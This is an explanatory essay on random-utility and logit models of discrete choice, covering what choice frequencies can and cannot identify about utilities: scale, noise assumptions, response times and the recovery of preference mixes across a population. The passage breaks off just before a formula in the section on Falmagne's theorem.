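# Inferring utilities from observed choices: what choice frequencies can and cannot identify

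## How does a random-utility model turn choice frequencies into utilities?

In economics, utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an option. A person offered a bus ride or a car journey takes whichever has the higher utility. Analysts can't observe utilities directly, so they observe choices and infer utilities that would account for them. Economists have done this for decisions about jobs, homes, brands and ways of getting to work. This is useful to a city that wants to know, before it builds a rail line, how many people will ride it and how much they would pay to arrive ten minutes sooner. When the options are separate things, such as a bus or a car, rather than amounts of a single good, this work is called discrete-choice analysis.

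The choices may come from ordinary life (revealed preferences) or from surveys in which people pick between made-up options (stated preferences). According to *Modelling travel behaviour* (Varotto, Krueger and Bierlaire, 2022), surveys let the analyst specify the choice exactly and ask about services that do not exist yet, but are somewhat less realistic. In both cases, the analyst starts with the choice set and the choice frequencies. The choice set is the options a person actually chooses from. An option's choice frequency is the share of occasions on which a person picks it, or the share of people who do.

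Suppose that 60 per cent of a town's commuters drive, 30 per cent take the bus and 10 per cent cycle. No single ranking of the three options can explain this split, because commuters who shared a ranking would all choose the same option. Nor can a fixed ranking explain why one commuter drives on most days and cycles on others. Treating the car as the true favourite and every other choice as error would discard most of the information in the frequencies, because a split of 51 to 49 would then mean the same as a split of 99 to 1.

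A random-utility model keeps the idea that people take the option with the highest utility and gives up the idea that the analyst can see all of it. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, write the utility of option i as

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

Here V is the systematic utility, the part that the analyst ties to recorded attributes such as price and travel time. The unobserved component ε covers everything else that affects an option's utility, and the analyst treats it as random. A person chooses option i when Vᵢ + εᵢ exceeds the same sum for every rival. As i's lead in V grows, a rival is less likely to have a large enough advantage in ε to cancel it, so people choose i more often. After specifying a probability distribution for ε, the analyst can use this relationship to infer utilities from choice frequencies.

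### From Thurstone to McFadden

McFadden's survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) traces the random-utility model to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who was looking for laws of perception in 1927. Thurstone supposed that the value a person perceives in a stimulus fluctuates around a mean, following a normal distribution. If two stimuli have mean values V₁ and V₂, the probability that the person picks the first is Φ((V₁ − V₂)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ measures the size of the fluctuations. Statisticians now call this the binary probit model.

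In 1959, Duncan Luce started from the choice probabilities themselves, with the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of two options is the same in every choice set that contains both. Varotto and colleagues explain that each option therefore has a positive number w, which Luce called its strict utility, and that the probability of choosing an option is its w divided by the sum of the w's of all the options in the set.

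In 1960, H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak connected Thurstone's and Luce's separate approaches by proving that every model of Luce's kind follows from some random-utility model. They also asked which tables of choice frequencies a random-utility model could produce, and found conditions for sets of three or four options. For example, a random-utility model cannot produce a table in which 80 per cent of people choose the car over the bus, 80 per cent the bus over the bicycle, and 80 per cent the bicycle over the car. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so however much people's rankings differ, the three shares can add up to at most 200 per cent, and here they add up to 240.

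Economists lacked a version of Luce's formula that they could fit to data on real people. McFadden (2000) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that before the 1960s applied work usually treated a whole market as one representative agent. In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974, McFadden took Luce's formula, made w the exponential of a systematic utility that depends on recorded attributes, and derived the result from a population of people who each maximise their own utility. Multinomial logit formulas already existed, but the derivation from an economic theory of choice was new, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the prize, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000).

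The psychologists treated a person's choice as itself a matter of chance. McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the choices look random to the analyst, who lacks information about people and options. In a later account for Access Magazine, he explained this apparent randomness through differences in taste. Self-interest leads some people to one option and others to another, and attributes such as cost determine the tipping point in the distribution of tastes where people switch. If the bus fare rises a little, only the riders near the tipping point leave, so the share of bus riders falls only slightly.

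### The logit formula, forwards and backwards

To calculate utilities from choice frequencies, the analyst has to choose a distribution for ε. The logit model assumes that each option's ε is drawn independently from the extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, for which the probability that ε falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Its density looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

The derivation is short. Suppose that the unobserved component of option i happens to equal t. Option i then beats option j if εⱼ is smaller than t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, which has probability exp(−exp(−(t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ))). Because the draws are independent, the probability that i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms, one for each rival. Averaging that product over all the values that t can take leaves

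Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where the sum runs over every option in the choice set, i included. If the spread of ε shrinks towards zero, the probability piles up on the option with the highest V, and the old model of one fixed ranking comes back as a limiting case.

Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another removes the sum, and taking logarithms removes the exponentials:

ln(Pᵢ / Pⱼ) = Vᵢ − Vⱼ

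The analyst can therefore calculate differences in utility from the shares. In the town with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the car's utility exceeds the bus's by ln(60/30) = ln 2 = 0.69 and the bicycle's by ln(60/10) = ln 6 = 1.79. The bus's utility exceeds the bicycle's by the difference, ln 3 = 1.10. Because the calculation gives only differences, analysts usually set one option's utility to zero. If the car's utility is zero, the bus's is −0.69 and the bicycle's is −1.79, and putting these values back into the formula returns 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The spread of ε sets the unit of utility. In this form of the logit model, ε has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the car's advantage over the bus is about half a standard deviation of everything the analyst did not record.

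Because the sum cancels when one choice probability is divided by another, the logit model also has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available or what they are like. This is hard to believe when a red bus joins a blue bus on the same route.

The 0.69 depends on the extreme-value distribution as well as on the town. McFadden's survey reports that, if the ε's are independent and share one distribution, only this distribution leads to Luce's formula (the survey calls it "Weibull", a name now usually given to a different distribution). Charles Manski, an econometrician, recalls in Tamer's *The ET Interview* (2019) that everyone recognised from the very beginning that the assumption was there for computational convenience, and that McFadden was explicit about it. Nobody chose the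 distribution because they knew that unrecorded influences followed it. Other distributions give different utility gaps. For a two-to-one split between two options, the gap is 0.38 standard deviations of the difference between the two ε's under the logit model and 0.43 under Thurstone's normal distribution.

Manski's own 1975 method dropped the curve and assumed only that the ε's within a choice set are independent draws from one common distribution, whatever its shape. A higher V still means a higher probability, so shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent still rank the car above the bus and the bus above the bicycle, but they no longer determine how far apart the V's are.

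Economists still disagree about the random term, ε. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, reports two standing complaints. One is that the random term implies unreasonably high values for new options and unrealistic patterns of substitution. The other is that the models depend on strong assumptions about functional form. The high values can arise because each option added to a choice set has its own draw of ε. Some people will draw a high one, and the model counts it as a benefit of the new product even if that product barely differs from the old ones.

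### From options to attributes

A utility for "the bus" is of little help to a planner who wants to know what a faster bus would do. The next step therefore breaks V down into attributes. In the simplest version V = βx, where x lists the recorded attributes of the option and β gives a weight for each. For a journey to work this might be

V = β(time) × minutes + β(cost) × dollars

The attributes can be transformed before they enter the utility function. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire mention taking the logarithm of travel time, and dividing cost by the traveller's income so that a dollar matters more to a poor traveller than to a rich one. Analysts usually also add a constant for each option (one of them set to zero) to capture the average effect of whatever they did not record about that option.

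In an invented example, commuters choose between a train and a bus that differ only in time and fare. When the fares are equal and the train is ten minutes faster, 73 per cent take the train. The log ratio, ln(73/27), is about 1.0, so saving ten minutes adds 1.0 to V, and β(time) is −0.10 per minute. When the train costs two dollars more, the split is 50–50 and the difference in V is zero. Two dollars therefore cancel ten minutes, and β(cost) is −0.50 per dollar. The analyst can then use both weights to predict choices at fares not yet observed. If the train costs four dollars more and is still ten minutes faster, the difference in V is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0, and the predicted train share is 27 per cent.

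Real data cover hundreds or thousands of people who face different times and fares, and no set of weights reproduces every share exactly. Researchers therefore use maximum likelihood, which finds the β that makes the recorded choices most probable. The principle is the same as in the two-step example.

An estimated β is meant to measure how much one more unit of an attribute changes systematic utility, in units of the scale, with the other attributes held fixed. The −0.10 means that each extra minute on the train cuts the odds of choosing it by about 10 per cent. The effect on an option's share depends on the starting share. A gain of 1.0 in V lifts a share of 50 per cent to 73, but a share of 90 per cent only to 96, because few people are left to win over. For many purposes the most useful quantity is the ratio of two weights. Dividing 0.10 by 0.50 shows that these commuters value their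 time at 20 cents a minute, or 12 dollars an hour, and the unit of utility cancels out.

All this assumes that the extra minutes are uncorrelated with everything in ε. If the slower service is also more crowded, and nobody recorded crowding, the weight on minutes will include some of the dislike of crowds.

### What the unobserved component contains

Much therefore depends on what goes into ε. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire list four sources, drawn from a 1977 paper by Manski.

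- Unobserved attributes are features of the options that matter to the traveller but are missing from the data, such as whether she can get a seat.
- Unobserved taste variation covers differences between people that the analyst has not recorded. Two clerks of the same age and income may feel quite differently about waiting in the rain.
- Measurement error enters because analysts often calculate travel times from a map of the network, and the traveller responds to the time she experiences.
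- Proxy variables stand in for what the analyst would have liked to record, as when the number of cars in a household stands in for whether a car is free that morning.

Every source of ε on this list is something the analyst does not know. The traveller knows about the seat and the rain, and Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire say that random-utility models assume she can discriminate perfectly between options. The list omits fluctuating perceptions, which were the source of randomness in Thurstone's original model. Yet a person who cannot quite tell which route is quicker will also make varying choices, and frequencies alone do not distinguish her from someone who can tell but has unrecorded reasons for choosing differently.

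The logit model treats the random part of utility, ε, as independent draws with the same variance for everyone, everywhere. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of empirical work on ε, concludes that this assumption is unlikely to hold. According to the review, differences between people are only one source of the unobserved variability, the variance probably changes between people, within people, over time and across places, and the random part is unlikely to be independent of the systematic part. The logit formula can still serve as an approximation, but utilities inferred with it depend on these questionable assumptions.

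### One person many times, or many people once

So far, "frequency" has covered both repeated choices by one person and single choices by many people. A psychologist in Thurstone's tradition may show one subject the same pair of stimuli a hundred times, while an economist with a travel survey usually has one choice from each respondent. McFadden notes in his survey that the two are formally equivalent. One person who draws a new utility function at every choice and maximises it produces the same choice probabilities as people drawn at random from a population in which tastes differ but each person's stay fixed. Economists welcomed this because it let them use Thurstone's mathematics without giving up the assumption that consumers are rational. It also means that the formula can't be used to tell which of the two situations produced the data.

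Two towns could both have shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for driving, taking the bus and cycling. In the town of switchers, everyone has the same V's and draws a fresh ε each morning, so every resident drives on about 60 per cent of days, takes the bus on 30 and cycles on 10. In the town of loyalists, 60 per cent of residents always drive, 30 per cent always take the bus and 10 per cent always cycle. A survey on a single morning finds the same shares in both towns, so the logit formula gives the car a V 0.69 higher than the bus's in each. That difference describes every switcher but none of the loyalists, because each loyalist makes the same choice every day.

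To read a population's choice frequencies as each person's choice probabilities, the analyst must assume homogeneity, meaning that everyone in the data has the same systematic utility and draws the unobserved component, ε, from the same distribution across her own choice occasions. The switchers satisfy this assumption, but the loyalists don't, because each loyalist has one fixed value of ε for each option and these values differ from person to person.

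Economists often use the model only to describe groups. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of McFadden's model, V is the same for everyone with the same recorded attributes, such as age and income, while ε is specific to the individual and may never change. The probability is then the chance that a person drawn at random from the group makes a given choice, and V expresses the group's "representative" tastes. On that reading, 0.69 correctly describes both towns as groups. That may be enough for a bus company that wants to forecast tomorrow's passengers. It is not enough for someone who wants to know what one particular resident would lose if the buses stopped, because among the loyalists a third of the people who now drive or ride would lose the only option they ever take, and the rest would lose nothing.

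### What identification means

No survey of the same kind, however large, would distinguish the two towns. Econometricians call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the model's assumptions, would determine its value. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2024) describes identification analysis as assuming full knowledge of the probability distribution behind the observable data, which sets an upper bound on what can be learned from any finite sample.

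Having too little data is a separate problem, which a larger sample can fix. If the shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent come from 100 commuters, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the car's lead in utility over the bus runs from about 0.25 to 1.13. With a million commuters and the same shares, it narrows to between 0.689 and 0.698. But even a million answers about one morning can't show whether the commuters are switchers or loyalists, because the two accounts are observationally equivalent, meaning that they imply the same choice frequencies in every choice set considered.

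Observing the same people on a second morning can quickly show whether they are loyalists or switchers. Every loyalist will repeat the first day's choice, but only 46 per cent of switchers will (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Identification also depends on the model's assumptions. Within the logit model, the car's lead of 0.69 over the bus is identified because only one gap in V is compatible with a choice ratio of two to one. If Manski's weaker assumption replaces the extreme-value curve, even data from a billion commuters will establish only that the car ranks above the bus, not the size of its lead.

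## What can choice frequencies never reveal about utility?

Suppose everyone in the town from the last section is a switcher, so the homogeneity assumption holds. An analyst with unlimited data knows their choice probabilities exactly but still cannot determine several things about their utilities. Some of these gaps are harmless because they concern only the units the analyst uses for utility. More seriously, without an assumption about ε, the analyst cannot tell from the frequencies which of two options people prefer.

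### The zero and the unit

The logit calculation gave only differences in utility, and the same holds for every random-utility model. Subtracting 100 from the V of both the car and the bus leaves every choice frequency unchanged, so the analyst can't tell from frequencies whether commuters enjoy both ways of getting to work or loathe both. Adding "stay at home" to the choice set helps a little, because the analyst then learns how much better or worse each journey is than staying at home, but not how good staying at home is.

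Taking differences also removes anything that adds the same amount to every option. A commuter has the same income whether she drives or takes the bus. If a higher income raises the V of both by the same amount, it doesn't change her choices, so the analyst can't estimate its effect. If it raises them by different amounts, the analyst can estimate the difference between the two effects but not each effect separately.

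The unit of utility is just as arbitrary. With the scale s written out, the logit formula for two options is

P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂)/s))

Choice frequencies cannot distinguish a strong preference combined with large unrecorded influences from a weak preference combined with small ones. Multiplying every utility by two, including its random part, never changes which option has the highest utility. A utility gap of 1 with a random part of scale 1 therefore gives the same share, 73 per cent, as a gap of 2 with a scale of 2.

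Analysts deal with this by fixing the scale in advance. The logit model in the last section gave each ε a standard deviation of 1.28, so a 73 per cent share means a gap of 1.0. Users of the probit model usually give the difference between the two ε's a standard deviation of 1, and then the same share means a gap of 0.62. Both numbers depend on the chosen scale, so neither gives the absolute size of the commuters' utility gap. An estimated weight of −0.10 per minute is likewise the true weight divided by an unknown scale. If two groups' estimated weights differ, the cause may be a difference in their scales rather than in their true weights.

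### Why willingness to pay survives

The train and bus commuters' value of time, 20 cents a minute, does not depend on the scale s. If the true weights on time and cost are b(time) and b(cost), the analyst estimates b(time)/s and b(cost)/s, and s cancels in their ratio, leaving b(time)/b(cost). If the unrecorded influences on these commuters' choices had been twice as large, the estimates would have been −0.05 and −0.25 instead of −0.10 and −0.50, but the value of time would still have been 20 cents a minute.

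Estimating willingness to pay does not require the logit curve either. It requires only that the distribution of the noise stay the same when times and fares change. Two offers chosen by the same share of travellers must then have the same lead in V, whatever shape the distribution has. If 73 per cent take a train that is ten minutes faster at the same fare, and 73 per cent also take one that is twenty minutes faster and two dollars more expensive, then the extra ten minutes are worth two dollars.

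Comparisons between utility gaps of different sizes are less reliable. Suppose people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time. Under the logit model, the second gap is twice the first. The ratio is 1.9 if the difference between the ε's follows a normal distribution, and only 1.65 if that difference is spread evenly over a fixed range. The unit of utility cancels in all three cases, but the ratio still depends on the assumed curve.

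### One frequency, two degrees of risk aversion

Time and cost weights multiply attributes, so dividing one weight by the other cancels the arbitrary unit of utility. Risk aversion instead changes the curvature of the utility function, and there the arbitrary unit causes more serious problems. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015 working paper, published in 2018) considers a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, for an average of $6.90. It uses a standard formula in which an amount m has utility m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω measures risk aversion (at ω = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of m). A person with an ω of 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a person with an ω above about 0.19 prefers the sure $5.

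One would expect the share of gambles to fall steadily as ω rises. In a logit model with the scale fixed at 1, it does not:

| Risk aversion ω | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble chosen (%) | 87 | 50 | 24.5 | 22 | 24.5 | 39 |

A person who takes the gamble 24.5 per cent of the time could have a risk aversion, ω, of either 0.5 or 1.15, and we cannot tell which from her choices between this pair, however many we observe. As ω rises, the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 move closer together while the noise keeps its spread. Beyond a certain point the noise outweighs the growing distaste for risk, and someone with a very large ω would choose almost at random.

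Choices between other gambles may help to separate 0.5 from 1.15, but they do not remove the problem. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such a turning point exists for every pair in which one gamble is riskier than the other, and for every model that adds independent and identically distributed noise to either of the two commonly used utility functions. Raising the stakes makes the problem worse because it moves the turning point towards the level of ω at which the person is indifferent. The econometrician Nathaniel Wilcox raised a related concern in 2011 about a narrower class of gambles. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) states the principle behind his criticism, which is that a more risk-averse person should more often pick the less risky of two gambles with the same average payoff.

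Apesteguia and Ballester recommend moving the noise from the utilities to ω itself. In this random parameter model, a person's risk aversion fluctuates from one choice to the next, and she takes the gamble whenever it is below 0.19. A higher average ω then always means fewer gambles, so each frequency of gambling fits only one average ω. They compared the two models on data from an existing experiment with 253 subjects. The usual model put average risk aversion at 0.66 and the random parameter model put it at 0.75. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The same anomaly can arise for impatience, but there the two models gave almost identical estimates, 0.27 and 0.26.

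The random parameter model removes an inconsistency, which is a good reason to prefer it for gambles. But it does so by replacing one assumption about unobserved randomness with another, and how cautious these subjects' choices look depends on which assumption the analyst adopts.

### When the worse option wins most of the time

Assumptions about noise can reverse an inferred preference as well as stretch or shrink it. Suppose a commuter either cycles or takes the bus, and cycling gives her 1 unit less utility on average. On the 60 per cent of mornings that are dry, the weather raises the utility of cycling relative to the bus by 2, so cycling is better by 1. On the other 40 per cent it rains, which lowers it by 3, so the bus is better by 4. This noise averages zero, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. If she always picks the better option that morning, she cycles 60 per cent of the time even though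 cycling is worse on average.

An analyst who records only the choices and fits a logit model to them will conclude that cycling has a higher utility than the bus by ln(60/40), or 0.41. This error would matter if a city had to close either the cycle path or the bus route. Closing the bus route would lower the traveller's utility by 4 units on four mornings in ten, an average of 1.6 per morning. Closing the cycle path would lower it by 1 unit on six mornings in ten, an average of 0.6. She would therefore lose more if the bus route closed, but the analyst would advise the city to keep the cycle path.

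Even a very lopsided choice frequency does not show which option is better on average. If an option is better by 1 on 99 mornings out of 100 and worse by 200 on the last, she chooses it 99 per cent of the time, but its average lead is negative. Only a share of 100 per cent would rule this out. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) write that choices reveal nothing about preferences without an assumption about the distribution of noise, a point they call well known but rarely stated. Conversely, a suitable assumption allows an analyst to "learn" almost anything. As an example, they cite a 2000 study by Buschena and Zilberman of how people choose between gambles. When the noise was assumed to have the same variance in every choice, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. When the variance was allowed to differ between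 choices, none of the alternatives improved on the standard theory.

If "preferred" is defined as "better on most mornings", the cyclist's 60 per cent share correctly shows that she prefers cycling, but only because of the definition. The share still doesn't measure how much she dislikes cycling in the rain, which is what the city needs to know. This definition can also make preferences circular. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of morning, and she ranks the options car, bus, bicycle on the first, bus, bicycle, car on the second, and bicycle, car, bus on the third. On two mornings out of three she then prefers the car to the bus, the bus to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the car.

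### How little must an analyst assume?

The logit model avoids the cyclist's problem by assuming a complete distribution for ε. Manski looked for something much weaker. In the two-option case, let ε stand for the difference between the two unobserved components. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, restates the condition from his papers of 1985 and 1988: at every combination of recorded attributes, the median of ε is zero. The noise then favours each option half the time. If the two V's are equal, each option gets half the choices, and any lead in V pushes the leader's share above half. (The distribution must also be continuous and have no gap around zero, so that a small lead has some effect.) In symbols,

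P₁ ≥ ½ exactly when V₁ ≥ V₂

Under this restriction, the noise may still be skewed, and its spread may change with the attributes, as it would if long journeys were less predictable than short ones. However, for each attribute combination, the analyst can learn only the sign of V₁ − V₂, not its size. With enough variation in times and fares, the analyst can still find where choices split 50–50 and, along that boundary, how many dollars offset a minute of travel. The weights therefore remain identified up to their common scale, which Komarova, for example, fixes by setting the length of the weight vector to 1.

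The cyclist violates the restriction, because her noise is positive on 60 per cent of mornings. Manski's 1988 paper handles such cases by moving the threshold. If the noise is positive 60 per cent of the time at every combination of attributes, then equal V's produce a 60 per cent share for cycling, and only a larger share shows that cycling has the higher V. But the analyst has to know the 60 per cent figure. If V contains a constant for each option, the analyst can move part of that constant into ε and shift the threshold without changing any predicted choice.

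Komarova shows that inattention can also move the threshold. Suppose that a commuter thinks only of the car on 20 per cent of mornings, and on the rest compares car and bus with noise that affects both equally. If the two V's are equal, she drives on 60 per cent of mornings (the 20 per cent plus half of the other 80), so a car share of 55 per cent would mean that the bus has the higher V.

For three or more options, Manski's 1975 assumption of independent draws from one common distribution already makes the shares rank the V's, so that

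Pⱼ ≥ Pₖ exactly when Vⱼ ≥ Vₖ

for every pair j and k. (This version of the result also supposes that ε can take any value.) A swap shows why. Suppose that the car has a higher V than the bus, and take any morning on which the bus wins. Exchange the two draws of ε. The car now has the draw that was good enough for the bus to win, on top of a higher V, so the car wins. Since the exchanged draws are just as likely as the original ones, the car must win at least as often as the bus. The argument doesn't need independence. As Komarova notes, later papers showed that the ε's may be correlated, provided that swapping the options' labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged, a property called exchangeability.

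The result holds even when people make some mistakes. In one of Komarova's examples, a person picks her best option with a fixed probability above chance and otherwise picks at random among the rest. The order of the shares still matches the order of the V's.

### Why the threshold breaks with three options

In a choice between two options, skewed noise or inattention moves one threshold up or down. Komarova considers choices among three or more, where these distortions generally do more than shift the boundaries between rankings, because how often people choose one option over another also depends on the other options.

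Suppose, for example, that a commuter can travel by car, red bus or blue bus. Whatever makes bus travel attractive on a given morning affects both buses almost equally, so their ε's are nearly identical, while the car has a separate ε with the same distribution. In any pair, each option has the larger ε half the time, so Manski's 50 per cent threshold works. When all three are available and have equal V's, the commuter takes the car on 50 per cent of mornings and each bus on 25 per cent. If the car's V is about 0.18 standard deviations of ε lower, the shares become 45 per cent for the car and 27.5 per cent for each bus, so the car has the largest share even though it has the lowest V.

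An analyst who thought the three ε's were independent would rank the car first from the same shares, which fit both accounts. Komarova proves more generally, for people who maximise utility, that if the analyst allows a broad class of noise distributions, including those that treat options differently, then in general no single rule for inferring rankings from shares works for the whole class.

The analyst can recover rankings again by committing to one distribution of the ε's and assuming that the recorded attributes can change only its overall level and spread, equally for all options. Each attainable set of shares then corresponds to only one set of V differences, measured in units of that spread. Someone who knew how the two buses' ε's vary together could therefore work out that the car ranks last. If the attributes change the distribution in other ways, opposite rankings can produce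 the same shares even when the weights are known.

Komarova finds a similar breakdown when people overlook options. She shows that, with three options and people who sometimes compare all three, a ranking rule can work for every exchangeable distribution of noise only if people are as likely to consider just the first and third options as just the second and third. The number of requirements grows with the number of options.

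An experimenter who can remove an option from the choice set can test the two accounts against each other. Without the blue bus, the commuter whose noise terms for the two buses are nearly identical will still drive on 45 per cent of mornings. Under the logit model she would drive on 62 per cent, because the ratio of driving to taking the red bus would have to stay at 45 to 27.5. Removing an option does not help with the cyclist, who has only two.

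### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use another kind of data, the time a person takes to decide. Psychologists have found that people answer easy questions faster than hard ones, whether they are judging which of two numbers is larger or choosing a favourite colour. A choice is easy when one option is much better than the other, so a quick decision is a sign of a large utility gap.

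Suppose the cyclist needs four seconds to decide on dry mornings, when cycling leads by only 1, and one second on wet mornings, when the bus leads by 4. Two seconds into her decision on each of 100 mornings, she would have chosen the bus 40 times and the bicycle never. The bicycle's majority comes entirely from slow decisions, which suggests that the utility differences behind it are small.

The formal condition makes the warning precise. Let p be the share of choices of x over y, and let Fₓ(t) be the proportion of x choices that the person makes within t seconds, with F_y(t) defined in the same way for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high a mean utility as y if

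F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × Fₓ(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, at every moment, the person must have chosen x at least as often as y up to then. Suppose she chooses x 30 times and y 10 times within two seconds, 50 and 30 times within four, and 60 and 40 times in all. If she has also chosen x at least as often as y up to every other moment, the data reveal a preference for x. When p is close to one half, the condition requires choices of y to be slower overall than choices of x, but when p is 0.9, choices of y can be much faster and the data can still reveal a preference for x.

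The proof uses the fact that a faster choice implies a larger utility lead. If x is chosen within t seconds, its utility was ahead of y's by at least some amount g at that moment, and the same g applies when y is chosen within t seconds. If the condition holds at every t, then for every g, x leads by at least g at least as often as y does. Adding up over all g shows that the average lead of x can't be negative. The analyst doesn't need to know which g corresponds to each t.

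The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it sometimes gives no answer. In the cyclist example, the bicycle fails the test after two seconds and the bus fails it once time has run out, so the data don't show which one the cyclist prefers. Having no answer is still better than the logit model's confident wrong one.

If the noise is symmetric, a majority share reveals a preference on its own, and response times also let the analyst rank two options that the person has never compared directly. Suppose she usually chooses a over a third option, z, and usually chooses b over z. For each comparison, the analyst finds the time by which she has chosen the better option in half of all trials. Under symmetric noise, the utility gap exceeds its mean in half of all trials, and she chooses the better option fastest in those trials, so this cut-off is the time she takes when the gap equals its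 mean. If the cut-off is 1.2 seconds for a and 3 seconds for b, then a lies further above z than b does, and the analyst predicts that she will choose a over b.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, report that in its original application to snack foods, this version of the method correctly predicted 81 per cent of choices from pairs it had not used. They then applied it to two existing experiments on gambles and compared it with four standard models that estimate each person's risk aversion. In the first experiment, 60 people made 960 choices each, facing the same 20 pairs of gambles repeatedly. The response-time method used only the choices that involved one reference gamble and correctly predicted 76 per cent of the others, while none of the standard models exceeded 60 per cent. In the second, 30 people faced each of ten pairs 20 times.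 The response-time method predicted 72 per cent correctly, and the standard models at most 59 per cent.

The improvement is large, but some of it may come from the response-time method's freedom to rank the gambles in any order, rather than from the timing data. The standard models had to describe each person by one number for risk aversion within a fixed formula. The predictions also relied on symmetric noise, so they do not test the more ambitious theorem, which works without that assumption. To predict how often people would choose each gamble, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani had to assume that the noise has the same shape in every pair, as logit and probit models do. The response-time method then lost its advantage over the standard models, although no standard model did better than it in both experiments.

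Even the theorem replaces one assumption with another. It requires that people decide faster when the utility gap at that moment is larger, and that the relationship between gap and time be the same whichever option they choose. The theorem still holds if decision times contain extra randomness, as long as it comes from an independent source and doesn't systematically reverse the relationship. But a commuter who taps "bus" out of habit decides quickly even if her utility gap is small, so her habit would look like a strong preference.

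For questions about numbers, researchers can check the assumption directly, because they know the right answer and how close the alternatives are. For preferences over gambles or delayed payments, the supporting studies that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite estimated utilities with a logit model and then found that decisions were faster when the estimated gaps were larger. That evidence depends on the kind of noise assumption the method is meant to avoid. Even so, the assumption concerns something researchers can measure, whereas nobody can observe the distribution of ε.

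The method also needs many timed choices between the same two options, which few data sets outside the laboratory contain. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) has since adapted it to large surveys to recover the preferences of groups and measure biases in how people respond.

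## Can the mix of preferences in a population be recovered from choice frequencies?

The last section assumed that everyone in town has the same systematic utilities. That assumption fails in the town of loyalists, where an analyst wants to know the mix, meaning the share of residents who hold each ranking of the options. She can't learn this from one survey, since a driver's second choice may be the bus or the bicycle. Suppose she instead has choice frequencies from every possible choice set, with no buses one week, no cars the next, and so on. The residents and their rankings stay the same, but she doesn't track individuals, so she knows only what share of residents chose each option from each set.

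With three options, these data are enough. Suppose 60 per cent of residents drive, 30 per cent take the bus and 10 per cent cycle, and that when nobody can drive, 75 per cent take the bus and 25 per cent cycle. The bus has gained 45 points, all from drivers, so 45 per cent of residents rank the car first, the bus second and the bicycle third. The other drivers, 15 per cent of residents, prefer the bicycle to the bus. Removing only the bus, and then only the bicycle, gives the shares of the remaining four rankings in the same way.

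### Fishburn's two towns

The method fails with four options. The standard example, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published in 1998, uses options a, b, c and d. The ranking abcd puts a first and d last. Fishburn compared a population split equally between abcd and badc with one split equally between abdc and bacd.

Suppose a is the car, b the train, c the bus and d the bicycle. Everyone in both towns prefers the car and the train to the bus and the bicycle. In the "speed town", residents disagree about how much speed is worth. Half pay for the faster option, preferring the car to the train and the bus to the bicycle (abcd), and the other half save money by taking the slower option in each pair (badc). In the "privacy town", residents disagree about sharing a vehicle. Half avoid it, preferring the car to the train and the bicycle to the bus (abdc), and the other half like company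 and have the reverse preference in each pair (bacd).

| Choice set | Speed town: abcd, badc | Privacy town: abdc, bacd | Shares in both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, train, bus, bicycle | car, train | car, train | car 50%, train 50% |
| car, bus, bicycle | car, car | car, car | car 100% |
| train, bus | train, train | train, train | train 100% |
| bus, bicycle | bus, bicycle | bicycle, bus | bus 50%, bicycle 50% |

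There are eleven choice sets with at least two options, and the other seven work out the same way. If a set contains both the car and the train, residents split evenly between them. If it contains only one of the two, everybody chooses it. The two towns are therefore observationally equivalent even though they have no ranking in common, so the analyst can't even tell which rankings exist.

The towns differ in which tastes go together. According to *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2022), an analyst can recover the share of people who prefer w to x and the share who prefer y to z, but not necessarily the share who hold both preferences. If a storm closes the roads and the railway, half of each town will want a bus. These passengers will be the drivers in the speed town and the train riders in the privacy town. A bus company therefore needs to know which town it serves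 to decide which neighbourhoods to send its buses to.

Turansick shows that with four or more options, even when the shares from every choice set fit the logit formula exactly, distributions of rankings other than the logit one produce the same shares. The logit model's extreme-value draws give every ranking some probability, so one can shift a little probability among four suitably related rankings without changing any choice frequency.

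### What the frequencies do determine

The mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne worked out in 1978 exactly how much the analyst can recover. Write P(x, A) for the share of people who choose x from the choice set A. Let q(x, A) be the share for whom x is the best option in A but worse than everything outside A. Falmagne's theorem says that two distributions of rankings are observationally equivalent exactly when they agree on q(x, A) for every option and every choice set. The analyst can calculate each q from the frequencies:

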